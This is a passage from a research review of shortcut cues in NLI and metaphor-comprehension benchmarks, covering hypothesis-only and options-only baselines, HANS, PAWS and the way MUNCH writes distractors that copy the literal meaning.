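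Language models leave their own cues when they write NLI data, so using them in place of crowd workers does not prevent hypothesis-only shortcuts. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers shown only model-written hypotheses predicted the labels with high accuracy. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses also did much better on another model's hypotheses than on human-written ones, which suggests that different models leave similar cues.

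### Answer options without questions

For multiple-choice tests, the equivalent is to show the options and hide the question. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger tried this in 2024 with four open models on three benchmarks. In 11 of 12 cases, the model scored higher than it would have by always choosing the most frequent answer. The highest score was 0.585, by Llama 2 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday knowledge. HellaSwag was the only one of the three in which people had written the right answers and a model had written the wrong ones, so the right and wrong answers may have differed in style. A metaphor test could have the same problem if linguists wrote the apt paraphrases and a language model wrote the inapt ones.

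The researchers also checked two other explanations. The models might have memorised the answer letters, so the researchers gave them the question with four identical copies of the right answer. Only a model that had memorised the letter could do well, and none did so convincingly. The models might also have inferred the hidden question. When Llama 2 wrote its own question for a set of science options and then chose the right answer, its question was often answerable from the options. In 42% of those cases, its question had the same meaning as the real one.

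Newer models do this more often. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave twelve models only the answer options, and all scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 0.557 on grade-school science questions. Reasoning before answering raised scores in 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark with the options alone, and in 25 of 36 with the full question. When models tried to guess the hidden science question in their written reasoning, they had guessed its meaning in 83% of the cases they answered correctly and 9% of those they got wrong. This reasoning passed several consistency checks, but it may not reflect how the models reached their answers. In *From Small to Large* (2026), the strongest models reconstructed about a quarter of hidden medical questions from their options.

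A model given "hierarchy" and "steps" might similarly guess that the hidden word was "ladder". That guess takes real knowledge of words, and calling it cheating would be harsh. Other successes are shallow. In one item, the question was what would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer found the answer. An options-only score counts both kinds of success together, so the tester has to read some of the items before deciding what is wrong with them.

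Prompting can also miss cues that training would find. Chandak and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, only the options from MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test with ten options per question. Guessing at random would score 10%. The model scored 23% when prompted and 41% after training on other option sets. They point out that a model does not necessarily use such cues when it can also see the question.

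To check whether a model uses the question, a tester can replace it with one from another item. In *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026), trained models that had scored up to 56% on validation items fell to between 23% and 27% when the questions were shuffled among the items. A baseline that never saw the questions reached 28% on the test set, so the options contained a small clue, but it added little to the trained models' scores. In a metaphor test, the tester would pair each set of candidates with a sentence from another item.

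### Metaphors and idioms with half the sentence missing

*Construction Artifacts in Metaphor Identification Datasets* (Boisson, Espinosa-Anke and Camacho-Collados, 2023) applies this check to figurative language. A model receives a sentence with a marked expression and classifies its use as figurative or literal. "Dark" is figurative when it describes an age but literal when it describes colors. The researchers trained three versions of BERT, a language model from 2018. One received the whole sentence with the expression marked, another received only the expression ("dark"), and the third received only the surrounding words, with the expression masked. Scores are macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms for each label and averages the results for the two labels. On a balanced dataset, random guessing scores about 50.

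On TroFi, a collection of newspaper sentences built around 50 verbs, models scored 75.78 with the full sentence, 74.42 with the verb masked, and 56.67 with the verb alone. On PIE, a dataset of idioms, they scored higher with the expression alone (91.14) than with the full sentence (88.81). Extra information should not make a question harder, so that difference probably comes from variation between training runs. When Boisson and colleagues split the data again and repeated the experiment five times, the two scores were almost equal, at 94.34 and 94.86.

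The masked score on TroFi is weaker evidence against the dataset than it looks. BERT was originally trained largely to guess masked words, so it may have recovered the missing verb, much as newer models recover a missing question. Even so, the dataset can't show that a model attends to the verb.

For idioms, a likely explanation is that the classifier learned which phrases are usually figurative. Boisson and colleagues tested this with a lexical split, in which no expression from the test items appears in training. On VNC, a set of verb-noun idioms, the expression-only score dropped from 89.96 to 63.27. On PIE it dropped only to 87.50, about the same as the full-sentence score of 87.10. Memorising phrases therefore cannot explain the PIE result. The form of the phrases might explain it, because the model was given each phrase as it appeared in the text, including word endings and any inserted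 words, but they did not test for that.

Two smaller datasets show that balancing can remove one shortcut but leave another. In a set of noun metaphors from psychology, each expression occurs once literally and once figuratively. With a lexical split, the expression alone gave exactly 50% accuracy, which is chance, but the context alone gave 86.7%. Another dataset puts three verbs into the same sentence, one literal and two figurative. The context alone was therefore useless, and BERT called every item figurative when it saw nothing else. The verb alone scored 70.73, above the 64.53 for the full sentence. Removing both shortcuts requires every expression and every context to occur equally often under each label.

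Boisson and colleagues then resampled the VU Amsterdam corpus, whose annotators had considered every word. Any word without a metaphor label can serve as a literal example, but if a word never occurs as a metaphor, a model can learn to label it literal without using the context. To prevent this, they drew literal examples from expressions that also occur as metaphors in the corpus. When they found no exact match, they used another form of the same word or, if there was none, an expression of the same word class. The table compares the result with three earlier versions. The gap is the full score minus the better of the two partial scores.

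| Version of the corpus | Everything | Expression only | Surroundings only | Gap | Gap with lexical split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With novelty scores | 75.5 | 77.4 | 62.8 | −1.9 | −0.4 |
| Shared task, verbs | 82.8 | 70.2 | 70.9 | 11.9 | 5.9 |
| Shared task, all word classes | 85.1 | 75.3 | 68.2 | 9.9 | 9.3 |
| Resampled | 85.4 | 63.3 | 75.9 | 9.5 | 9.6 |

The resampled version has a much wider gap than the version with novelty scores, and than TroFi or PIE. Its advantage over the two shared-task versions is less clear. Its gap is slightly narrower than both of theirs with the ordinary random split, and only slightly wider with the lexical split. Boisson and colleagues describe the gap as over 10 points, but by their figures it is about 9.5. Resampling made the expression alone much less informative, as intended, but the surroundings alone still scored 75.9, more than in any of the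 other versions. Boisson and colleagues also caution against comparing gaps across datasets, because the proportion of metaphors differs.

The study covers only BERT, an older model, and tests whether it can detect figurative words, not whether it can tell what they mean. But the cues the study found are in the data, so newer models trained on TroFi or PIE will be exposed to them too.

### Substitutes for a lone word, and sentences out of order

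In their experiment with twenty substitutes, Ye and colleagues hid the sentence from prompted models for one of the two lists. Agreement between the lists, which they call the anchor score, averaged 65 to 79 when models looked for a metaphorical replacement for a literal word, and 73 to 82 when they looked for a literal replacement for a metaphorical word. Even among the more novel metaphors, over half of DeepSeek-R1's pairs of lists shared a word and so got the full score.

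To interpret these figures one needs to know what unrelated words would score, and Ye and colleagues do not report it. A rough calculation shows why it matters. If each list were a random draw of twenty words from a pool of N, the probability of at least one shared word would be about

1 − (1 − 20/N)²⁰

With a pool of 2,000 words this is 18%, and with 500 words it is 56%. Lists without a shared word are still scored by their highest cosine, which for DeepSeek-R1's novel metaphors was mostly between 0.2 and 0.5. Taking 0.35 as typical, unrelated lists would average about 47 out of 100 with the larger pool and 71 with the smaller. The observed scores are well above 47, but several models would score little or no higher than 71. These estimates treat the lists as random draws. In real lists, substitutes for unrelated words come from different parts of the vocabulary, which makes a match less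 likely, but models may favour common words, which makes it more likely.

The tester can easily get the real baseline from the saved answers by comparing each word's list made without a sentence to the in-sentence list for another word of the same class. A stricter measure would also help, because two lists with one word in common currently score the same as two identical lists. Counting the shared words, or comparing only the first suggestion in each list, would separate these cases.

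In the other experiment, Ye and colleagues disrupted the grammar of sentences from Tong and colleagues' dataset while largely keeping the words, and asked the same seven models whether each sentence contained a metaphor. Scrambling the word order reduced GPT-4's accuracy from 34.7% to 12.9% and Qwen-Turbo's from 30.4% to 1.2%. They also replaced the metaphorical word with a related word of the wrong part of speech, changing "The council appealed by case stated" to "The council complainant by case stated", for example. This raised every model's accuracy, with GPT-4 reaching 43.7% and DeepSeek-R1 rising from 28.7% to 46.4%. Moving the metaphorical word elsewhere in the sentence had smaller and less consistent effects.

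Ye and colleagues conclude that odd grammar can act as a cue for metaphor. That is plausible, but the sentences they list for this experiment all contain a metaphor. If the experiment used only those sentences, accuracy is just the share that a model labels metaphorical, and the rise may mean only that models apply that label more often to strange sentences. Testing literal sentences with the same grammatical changes would settle this. The wrong-class version also covers only about 1,300 of the 2,900 sentences, so part of the change could be due to which sentences were included. Llama 3.1 8B stayed between 50% and 54% throughout, which could mean that its answers didn't depend on the sentences at all.

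### Scores near chance

A partial-input score near chance rules out only the cues that the tested model could find. GoldenSwag, for example, is a subset of HellaSwag selected to reduce its known flaws, and prompted models score lower on GoldenSwag's options alone than on HellaSwag's. But when Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the options alone, it reached 93% on GoldenSwag, compared with 87% on HellaSwag.

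Ovcharov found a similar problem with stronger models. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered each of the 11,990 Ukrainian examination items eight times, seeing only the options in random order, and Ovcharov removed the items it got right at least five times. On the remaining 8,128, Haiku scored 0.204, which is below chance. GPT-5.6 scored 0.515 on the same items without seeing the questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.493. Most of the other models tested scored barely higher than their position bias would predict. The examination had been public since 2024, but Ovcharov found no sign that memorization explained the high scores. A tester should therefore run the check with the strongest model available, record which model that was, and repeat the check when a stronger one appears.

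The type of option also matters. The same probe gave chance-level results on LEXam, another legal benchmark, whose options take the form "i and iii" and mean nothing without the question. Metaphor tests lack this protection because their options are words and paraphrases that mean something on their own.

Some shortcuts depend on the relation between two parts of an item, and a model cannot use them when either part is hidden. The similarity rule compares "ladder" with the candidates, so an options-only run cannot detect it. Word overlap depends on both the premise and the hypothesis, so a hypothesis-only classifier could score at chance even on a dataset where counting shared words predicts every label. To detect that shortcut, a tester has to show both sentences and write shortcut-breaking items.

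## Testing inference on sentences where shared words mislead

A simple item that tests for the word-overlap shortcut pairs the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" with the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor". The hypothesis uses only words from the premise but does not follow from it, so a model that answers "entailed" whenever the words match will get this pair wrong.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), the best-known test of this kind. It targets three rules that a model might use instead of inference.

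| Rule | The model answers "entailed" if | Pair on which the rule is right | Pair on which the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | every word of the hypothesis is in the premise | The banker near the judge saw the actor. / The banker saw the actor. | The doctors visited the lawyer. / The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| Subsequence | the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. / Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. / The lawyer danced. |
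| Constituent | the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted. / The judges shouted. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. / The actor slept. |

Each rule is a special case of the one above it. McCoy and colleagues had good reason to expect models to learn these rules from MultiNLI, where the overlap rule gives the right answer for 2,158 training pairs and the wrong one for 261. In 133 of those 261 pairs, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, so a model could handle them with a separate rule about "not" and keep the overlap rule for everything else.

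### How HANS works and what it found

HANS has thirty templates, ten for each rule. For each rule, five templates produce entailed pairs, where the rule gives the right answer, and five produce non-entailed pairs, where it gives the wrong one. One template for the subsequence rule has a premise of the form "The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]" and the hypothesis "The [noun 2] [verb]". McCoy and colleagues generated 1,000 pairs from each template, 30,000 in all. They chose words that made every sentence plausible, so a model could not reject a hypothesis just because it was absurd, like "The book read the student". They also made sure that the items for a broader rule did not fall under a narrower one.

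McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI. Decomposable Attention matches words between the two sentences and ignores word order. ESIM reads the words in sequence, and SPINN combines them according to a grammatical tree. The fourth model, BERT, was pretrained on a large body of general text. The models labeled each pair "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral", and the researchers counted the last two as non-entailed. The table gives accuracy in percent.

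| Model | MultiNLI | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Non-entailed: overlap | Non-entailed: subsequence | Non-entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

BERT's average over the six HANS columns is 55%, which is close to chance, but its scores on the separate columns rule out guessing. Its few correct answers on non-entailed pairs came from a small number of templates. It scored 39% when the premise joined two nouns with "and" ("The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" / "The presidents saw the tourists") but 0% when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object.

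Every HANS hypothesis consists of words from its premise, so the results cannot show whether a model relies on word overlap or answers "entailed" to any pair of short, simple sentences. Pairs drawn from the same vocabulary, but with few words shared between premise and hypothesis, would have distinguished the two explanations.

People found HANS fairly hard too. The 95 crowd workers who passed a set of control questions averaged 76%, and three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed ones (77%), so their mistakes probably did not come from the overlap rules. A designer who collects human scores for a metaphor test should split them the same way.

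### Adding misleading pairs to the training data

McCoy and colleagues then retrained the models on MultiNLI plus 30,000 new pairs from the same thirty templates, which made the training set about 8% larger. BERT now scored 100% in all six columns, and ESIM scored at least 99%. Decomposable Attention still scored only 26% on the non-entailed overlap pairs, as expected for a model that ignores word order.

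BERT could have earned a perfect score after such training just by memorising the templates, so the researchers repeated the training with some templates left out and tested the models on those. On non-entailed pairs with a relative clause ("The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" / "The banker called the tourists"), BERT rose from 18% to 84% without having trained on that template. On passive sentences it scored 0%, because it had learned a new shortcut, which was to give passives the label they had carried in training. When the training data contained only non-entailed passives, BERT labelled the entailed ones non-entailed, and when it contained only entailed passives, BERT made the opposite mistake.

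The benefit also carried over unevenly to comparisons, which HANS does not contain. On short non-entailed pairs that swap the animals in a sentence like "the cat is not more nasty than the dog," BERT's accuracy rose from 28% to 73%, but on longer versions it rose only from 26% to 33%. A developer who trains a model on metaphor items designed to break shortcuts should therefore hold out whole types of item for testing, not just individual sentences.

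### Added phrases, reordered words and single substitutions

In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) tested word matching by editing existing sentences. They first attributed 29 of 100 errors made by a leading MultiNLI model to word overlap. They then added "and true is true" to the end of every hypothesis, which lowers the overlap without changing the correct label. The same model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 47.2%. With "and false is not true", which also introduces a negation, it fell to 39.5%.

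These drops are harder to interpret than the HANS results, because the added phrase is odd as well as new. When Naik and colleagues instead added "and true is true" five times to the end of the premise, the model fell to 48.2%, even though the premise still contained every hypothesis word it had before. The strange wording may therefore have caused at least part of the damage. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) reports that newer models had almost no loss from the longer premises, but strong negation words still misled them.

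PAWS, a dataset of 108,463 sentence pairs, tests whether a model can recognise paraphrases when word order matters. One example from Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) pairs flights from New York to Florida with flights from Florida to New York. A program rearranged the words of a real sentence and kept the result if a language model scored it as natural enough. Most of the rearranged sentences had a different meaning, so the researchers also translated sentences into German and back to get paraphrases with high word overlap. Five people judged each pair, and the researchers kept the pairs on which at least four agreed.

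BERT was trained on pairs of Quora questions, where questions made of the same words usually mean the same thing. It scored over 90% on ordinary Quora pairs and 33% on the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. About 31% of those PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so a program that accepted every pair would have scored almost the same as BERT. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised BERT's score on PAWS pairs to 85%.

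*Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg, 2018) presents the most similar of these tests to a metaphor substitution test. Each pair consists of a premise from the SNLI training data and a copy with one word or short phrase replaced. "A little girl is very sad" entails "A little girl is very unhappy", but "The man is holding a saxophone" contradicts "The man is holding an electric guitar", because SNLI treats both sentences as describing the same scene. Crowd workers checked the labels of all 8,193 pairs. Three models that had scored between 84.7% and 87.9% on SNLI scored between 51.9% and 65.6% on the new pairs. The researchers estimated human accuracy at 94.1%.

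Of the 8,193 pairs, 7,164 are contradictions, so a program that always answered "contradiction" would score 87%. None of the models scored that high, not even one with access to WordNet, which reached 83.5%. Glockner and colleagues therefore recommend their set only as a supplement to the ordinary test. Scores by type of item are more useful than the total. Decomposable Attention scored 97.5% on synonyms but 15.2% on pairs of countries, such as Mexico and Peru, as one would expect if it treated nearly identical sentences as equivalent.

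Glockner and colleagues also grouped the contradictions by the cosine similarity of the two exchanged words. Decomposable Attention got 46.2% right when the similarity was between 0.5 and 0.6, and its accuracy fell steadily to 20.2% for similarities above 0.9. This is direct evidence of a similarity shortcut in a trained model, but the comparison doesn't isolate similarity, because some words with close vectors, such as country names, may have been harder for other reasons. ESIM, which could adjust its word vectors during training, seems to have learned individual word pairs. It scored 40.2% on pairs that never appeared in a training contradiction and 98.5% on those that appeared at least a hundred times.

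### Larger models and longer training

One model's low score on HANS does not show that all models of its kind use the overlap rule. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) compared copies of BERT that performed about equally well on MultiNLI but scored anywhere from 5% to 55% on the non-entailed overlap pairs of HANS. Testers who train a model should therefore repeat the training several times before drawing conclusions about the method.

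Model size and training time also affect performance on these sentences. In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) trained models of different sizes and tested each after one pass through the training data and again after six. They repeated each training run six times, and the table gives their median results, in percent, for MultiNLI and the overlap part of HANS.

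| Model | Passes | MultiNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, non-entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8 | 97.3 | 3.6 |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5 | 62.0 | 43.5 |
| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9 | 91.1 | 27.6 |
| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9 | 99.4 | 9.7 |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 87.1 | 98.0 | 76.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8 | 99.8 | 81.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3 | 99.6 | 92.4 |

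Longer training raised RoBERTa-base's score by 67 points on the non-entailed pairs but by just over one point on MultiNLI. Someone who watched only the MultiNLI score would have missed the larger gain and might have stopped training too early.

Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on overlap by subtracting accuracy on non-entailed pairs from accuracy on entailed ones. For BERT-base, this gap shrank from 93.7 points to 18.5, but nearly half of the reduction came from the model getting worse on entailed pairs. Its average accuracy over the two kinds rose only from about 50% to 53%. BERT-base had largely stopped following the overlap rule without learning the task, so the gap alone can be misleading.

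Other tasks did not improve equally. On PAWS, the best model reached 56.6%, below the roughly 69% a program would get by rejecting every pair. Larger models were better at judging whether a passage contains the answer to a question, but longer training made little difference. *Generalization in NLI* (2021) adds that size helps on HANS only beyond a certain point, as going from the smallest BERT to a medium one brought no improvement.

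Bandel and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from the rare training examples that break the rule. They found that larger models were much better than smaller ones at predicting improbable sentences, but only slightly better at predicting probable ones. This fits their explanation but does not show that it accounts for the HANS scores.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Small models trained on MultiNLI still fail HANS. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) trained BERT-base and RoBERTa-base three times each, with up to five passes through the data. On non-entailed pairs, BERT-base averaged 9.5% accuracy for overlap, 1.4% for subsequence and 5.3% for constituent. RoBERTa-base averaged 80.5%, 30.2% and 40.7%. A model can therefore score well on the overlap pairs, the only part of HANS that Bandel and colleagues used, and still score poorly on the rest.

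Their study also tests whether shared words themselves cause the wrong answers, a question HANS left open. A language model proposed surface patterns that might predict a label in MultiNLI, and a program checked which ones did. GPT-4o then rewrote sentence pairs to remove a pattern while keeping the right label, and the researchers measured whether the trained model became less likely to give the label the pattern predicted. Removing overlap had this effect on both BERT and RoBERTa. The edits were imperfect. A human reviewer judged that 45 of 50 had kept their label, and some edits removed several patterns at once.

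One pattern, "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, strongly predicted contradiction in the data but had no measurable effect on either model. As with the hypothesis-only scores, a cue's presence in the data does not prove that a model uses it.

The best of several correction methods raised BERT-base's scores on the three kinds of non-entailed pair to 55.5%, 19.3% and 34.7%, and RoBERTa-base's to 90.2%, 39.8% and 55.2%. It trains the main model alongside a simple model that is given only the shortcut features, so that learning those features helps the main model less during training. BERT's overlap score still varied widely between training runs.

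Large prompted models do much better. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, gave GPT-4o the HANS pairs and asked for a yes or no. It scored 82% with no worked examples and 82% with five. BERT-base, which they trained on MultiNLI for comparison, scored 52%. GPT-4o's score is above the crowd workers' 76% and below the linguists' 97%.

Min and colleagues do not give separate scores for the two labels, but their figures set limits on them. Half of the HANS pairs are non-entailed, so GPT-4o must have got about 64% of these right even if it made no mistakes on the other half. In another run, they added a graph of each sentence's meaning that shows who did what to whom. Accuracy rose to 87%, and the model answered "no" 1,759 more times. If the counts cover all 30,000 pairs, these two changes imply that the model corrected roughly 1,600 wrong answers on non-entailed pairs,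 about a tenth of all such pairs. Its accuracy on those pairs without the graphs was therefore between 64% and 90%. Even 64% is far above what a model would get by following the overlap rule, but a model that scored 90% could still be relying on the rule to some extent.

GPT-4o came out in 2024, and much stronger models have appeared since, so current models would probably score higher. HANS has been public since 2019, so they may have been trained on its original pairs. Testers should therefore fill the templates with new nouns and verbs. They should also report the non-entailed score for each template.

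Some researchers still doubt that success on NLI involves much reasoning. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, argues that language models mostly recognise patterns, because their accuracy falls on data unlike their training data. His evidence on NLI comes from older models. In one study he cites, BERT scored suspiciously well on meaningful pairs after training on meaningless ones. In another, on sentences from computer science papers, RoBERTa scored 77 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, Llama-2 scored 52 and human experts scored 89. Lappin's argument needs a steep decline on unfamiliar data, but RoBERTa lost only about two points when tested on a different branch of computer science. He makes a strong case about BERT, but his evidence reveals little about the models of 2026.

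### Familiar statements

A prompted model can also answer an NLI question from memory. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, tested whether models label a hypothesis as entailed because they already classify it as true. They used LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B, all now outdated.

McKenna and colleagues first asked each of three models whether the hypothesis, on its own, was true, false or unknown. They then replaced the verb phrase of the premise with a random one that fitted the same kinds of people or things. For example, the premise "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails the hypothesis "George Bush is a politician from Texas", but the replacement premise, "George Bush resided in Texas", does not. The hypothesis is just as familiar as before, so a model that still answers "entailed" may be relying on what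 it knows about Bush. The models were 1.9 to 2.2 times as likely to make this mistake when they had called the hypothesis true. About 10% of the random premises happened to entail their hypotheses, so some answers counted as mistakes were correct. McKenna and colleagues also report similar errors in GPT-4.

The models also had a second bias, which involved word frequency. Specific words entail more general ones, as "sprint" entails "run", and they tend to be rarer. A model can therefore often guess the direction of an entailment by checking whether the premise uses the rarer expression. The models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to answer "entailed" wrongly when the premise used the rarer expression.

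Familiarity could affect a metaphor test if the paraphrases are general truths. A model might accept "Time is valuable" as a paraphrase of "Time is money" just because it is a familiar truth. Pairing the same paraphrase with "Time is a river" would expose this. Sentences about invented people, such as those about Mark's promotions, carry less of this risk because the model has not learned facts about them in training.

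### What carries over to figurative language

HANS changes the grammar of a sentence but keeps the meanings of its words fixed. For example, "visited" means the same thing in "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors", and only the roles differ. A metaphor substitution test instead keeps the grammar fixed and changes a word. Knowing who did what to whom does not help a model choose between "hierarchy" and "steps" for the company ladder, because both sentences have the same structure. A model's score on HANS therefore does not show whether it can interpret metaphors.

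The strict overlap rule does not apply to most substitution items, since the substitute is usually a word that the original sentence lacks. Only a looser rule, which accepts sentences that share most of their words, could apply there. Glockner and colleagues' pairs test that looser rule, and their results on word similarity suggest how a model might wrongly accept "steps". But their word pairs, such as "Mexico" and "Peru", have much the same relation in every sentence, and a simple program that looked up such relations in WordNet scored 85.8%. A list of fixed relations cannot determine the right substitute for "ladder", which depends on the sentence.

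Automatic edits that are safe in literal sentences can also produce mislabeled items when the sentences are figurative. Naik and colleagues made contradictions by replacing words with their antonyms, and they warn that this may fail inside a metaphor. "Sharp" and "blunt" are opposites when they describe a knife, but a sharp remark can also be blunt, so people need to check the labels of automatically edited figurative items.

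Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri cite Naik and colleagues to support their view that word overlap helps models on figurative NLI. The support is weak because the 2018 tests used much older models and mostly literal sentences. Better evidence would come from figurative pairs built like those in HANS, with high word overlap under both labels and the correct label depending on the figurative word. For example, the premise "The lawyer attacked the doctor's argument" could be paired with the hypothesis "The lawyer attacked the doctor". The hypothesis makes sense and shares all its main words with the premise, but a model has to recognise that criticising what someone said is not the same as assaulting them. "The doctor attacked the lawyer's argument" would be a poor hypothesis because a model can reject it from the grammar alone, and "The lawyer punched the doctor's argument" would be little better because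 it is nonsense if taken literally.

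## Writing wrong answers that copy the literal meaning

The ladder question comes from the Metaphor Understanding Challenge Dataset (MUNCH), which Tong and colleagues built to catch models that rely on lexical similarity. Its wrong answers, such as "steps", restate the literal meaning of the metaphorical word. When Tong and colleagues checked the words in their dataset, they found that the similarity rule does not always choose these wrong answers. If it did, a high score would be good evidence of interpretation.

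### From a corpus sentence to a test item

The sentences come from the VU Amsterdam corpus. Tong and colleagues wanted a smaller share of conventional metaphors than ordinary text contains, because those may appear many times in a model's training data. An earlier study had collected novelty scores from crowd workers on a scale from −1 to 1, and Tong and colleagues dropped every word that scored below −0.3. This filter is mild, since a large share of the remaining words score between −0.3 and 0.3, which makes them conventional or only slightly novel. The low threshold kept the dataset large and varied. A designer who needs metaphors that readers must work out for themselves would need a higher threshold and would get fewer items.

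Each metaphorical word also had to be replaceable by a single word. This excluded explicit comparisons such as "like the back of my hand", runs of metaphorical words such as "great leap forward", and names such as "Nord Stream". The sentence about Mark's promotions passed both filters, along with 2,969 others.

Five native English speakers then supplied right answers for each sentence. They saw the original sentence above a copy with the metaphorical word left blank, and filled the blank with one word that kept the meaning. The instructions warned them not to trust a thesaurus blindly. In "The artist captured her perfectly", "portrayed" works, but "imprisoned" does not, although a thesaurus lists it under "capture". For "ladder", the speakers offered "hierarchy" and "payroll".

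Tong and colleagues chose the apt suggestion that the most workers had given. They broke ties in favour of the word that belonged most clearly to the target domain. For a sentence that mentioned someone's "attack" on part of British society, five workers gave five different words. The researchers chose "remarks" over "incursion", which is as warlike as "attack". For the ladder sentence, they chose "hierarchy".

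To write the wrong answers, an annotator looked up the metaphorical word in WordNet, found the senses more basic than the one in the sentence, and went through their synonyms, or more general terms where WordNet had no synonyms. A candidate had to change the sentence's meaning, suggest that someone had mistaken the literal sense for the intended one, and leave the sentence grammatical. "Steps" meets all three conditions. So does "sandbagged" in place of "stunned" in "Paula repeated, stunned", because it belongs with the sense of hitting somebody. "Communications" fails as a substitute for "signs" in "signs of forgery" because, although it changes the meaning, it has no necessary connection with physical signs. The grammar condition also removes the cue that gave away many answers in FN+, the word-replacement dataset that Poliak and colleagues examined.

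A second annotator, a doctoral student who specialised in metaphor, repeated this work on 200 sentences. Agreement between the two was high, at 0.84 on a coefficient that corrects for chance and reaches 1 when agreement is perfect. But the first annotator had found a wrong answer for all 200 sentences, so the coefficient does not measure whether a second person would have found wrong answers for the sentences the first had passed over. Only 991 of the 2,970 sentences yielded a usable wrong answer, so a designer who follows this method should expect to lose about two thirds of the sentences at this step.

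The finished multiple-choice part has 1,492 items, built on 728 sentences from academic writing, news and fiction. Each item, which Tong and colleagues call a triple, consists of a sentence and two candidate words, A and B. The model can answer A, B, "both" or "neither". Most items have one apt word, but 375 have none and 45 have two. In the ladder item, as it appears in Tong's 2026 thesis, A is "steps" and B is "hierarchy", so the right answer is B.

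One rule in the annotation guidelines could penalise a model for a sensible answer. A substitute that makes the sentence ambiguous counts as inapt, even if one reading matches the original. "Paula repeated, sandbagged" is ambiguous in this way, so a model that accepts "sandbagged" based on the matching reading gets the item wrong.

### Literal synonyms that keep the metaphor

Owers and colleagues used a similar method to write inapt paraphrases of their 171 verb metaphors. For example, they turned "The news leaked" into "The news flowed". The average rank correlation between pairs of their ten judges was 0.589, which the researchers consider reasonable.

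One of their items shows a difficulty with this method. For "Sales climbed", the candidates are "Sales increased" and "Sales mounted". The wrong answer, "mounted", is a synonym of "climbed" in its literal sense, but it also shares the figurative sense. Costs and debts mount, and many readers would accept the word for sales too.

Novel metaphors probably make this worse. "Steps" is wrong for Mark's career because English speakers have settled on "ladder" for that meaning. There is no such settled wording for "Fear coiled around his heart", so "Fear wound around his heart" gives much the same picture and would be a poor wrong answer. A literal synonym is most clearly wrong when the figurative sense is tied to one particular word, as happens with conventional metaphors. MUNCH's annotators had to reject any substitute that left the meaning unchanged. That was right for each item, but it may have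 raised the multiple-choice part's share of conventional metaphors, which the novelty threshold was meant to reduce.

### Opposites, true facts and changed subjects

Other datasets avoid this problem by using wrong answers of a different kind, each of which leaves its own way to the right answer.

Wrong answers often state the opposite of the correct meaning. One dataset pairs "Actions speak louder than words" with the contradiction "Actions are not louder than words". Tong and colleagues point out that this contradiction repeats the metaphorical word and negates it, so a model may spot it more easily than "Actions are not more important than words". Some words also lack an obvious opposite like the one "help" has in "hurt". The noun "hierarchy" is an example, and 40% of the metaphorical words in MUNCH are nouns.

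A designer can also keep the metaphorical word and change the subject. An older dataset offers "the wheels of a car turn slowly" as a wrong paraphrase of "the wheels of justice turn slowly". This answer tests for a literal reading, but a model can reject it just because it is about cars.

In *Psychologically-informed chain-of-thought prompts for metaphor understanding in large language models*, Prystawski, Thibodeau and colleagues (2022) wrote four kinds of paraphrase for each of 280 metaphors and scored them from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). For "A bagpipe is a newborn baby", the best is "A bagpipe is loud". "A bagpipe is delicate" scores 3 because it transfers a real but less fitting property of babies. "A bagpipe is a musical instrument" scores 2 because it is true but has nothing to do with babies, and "A bagpipe is quiet" scores 1.

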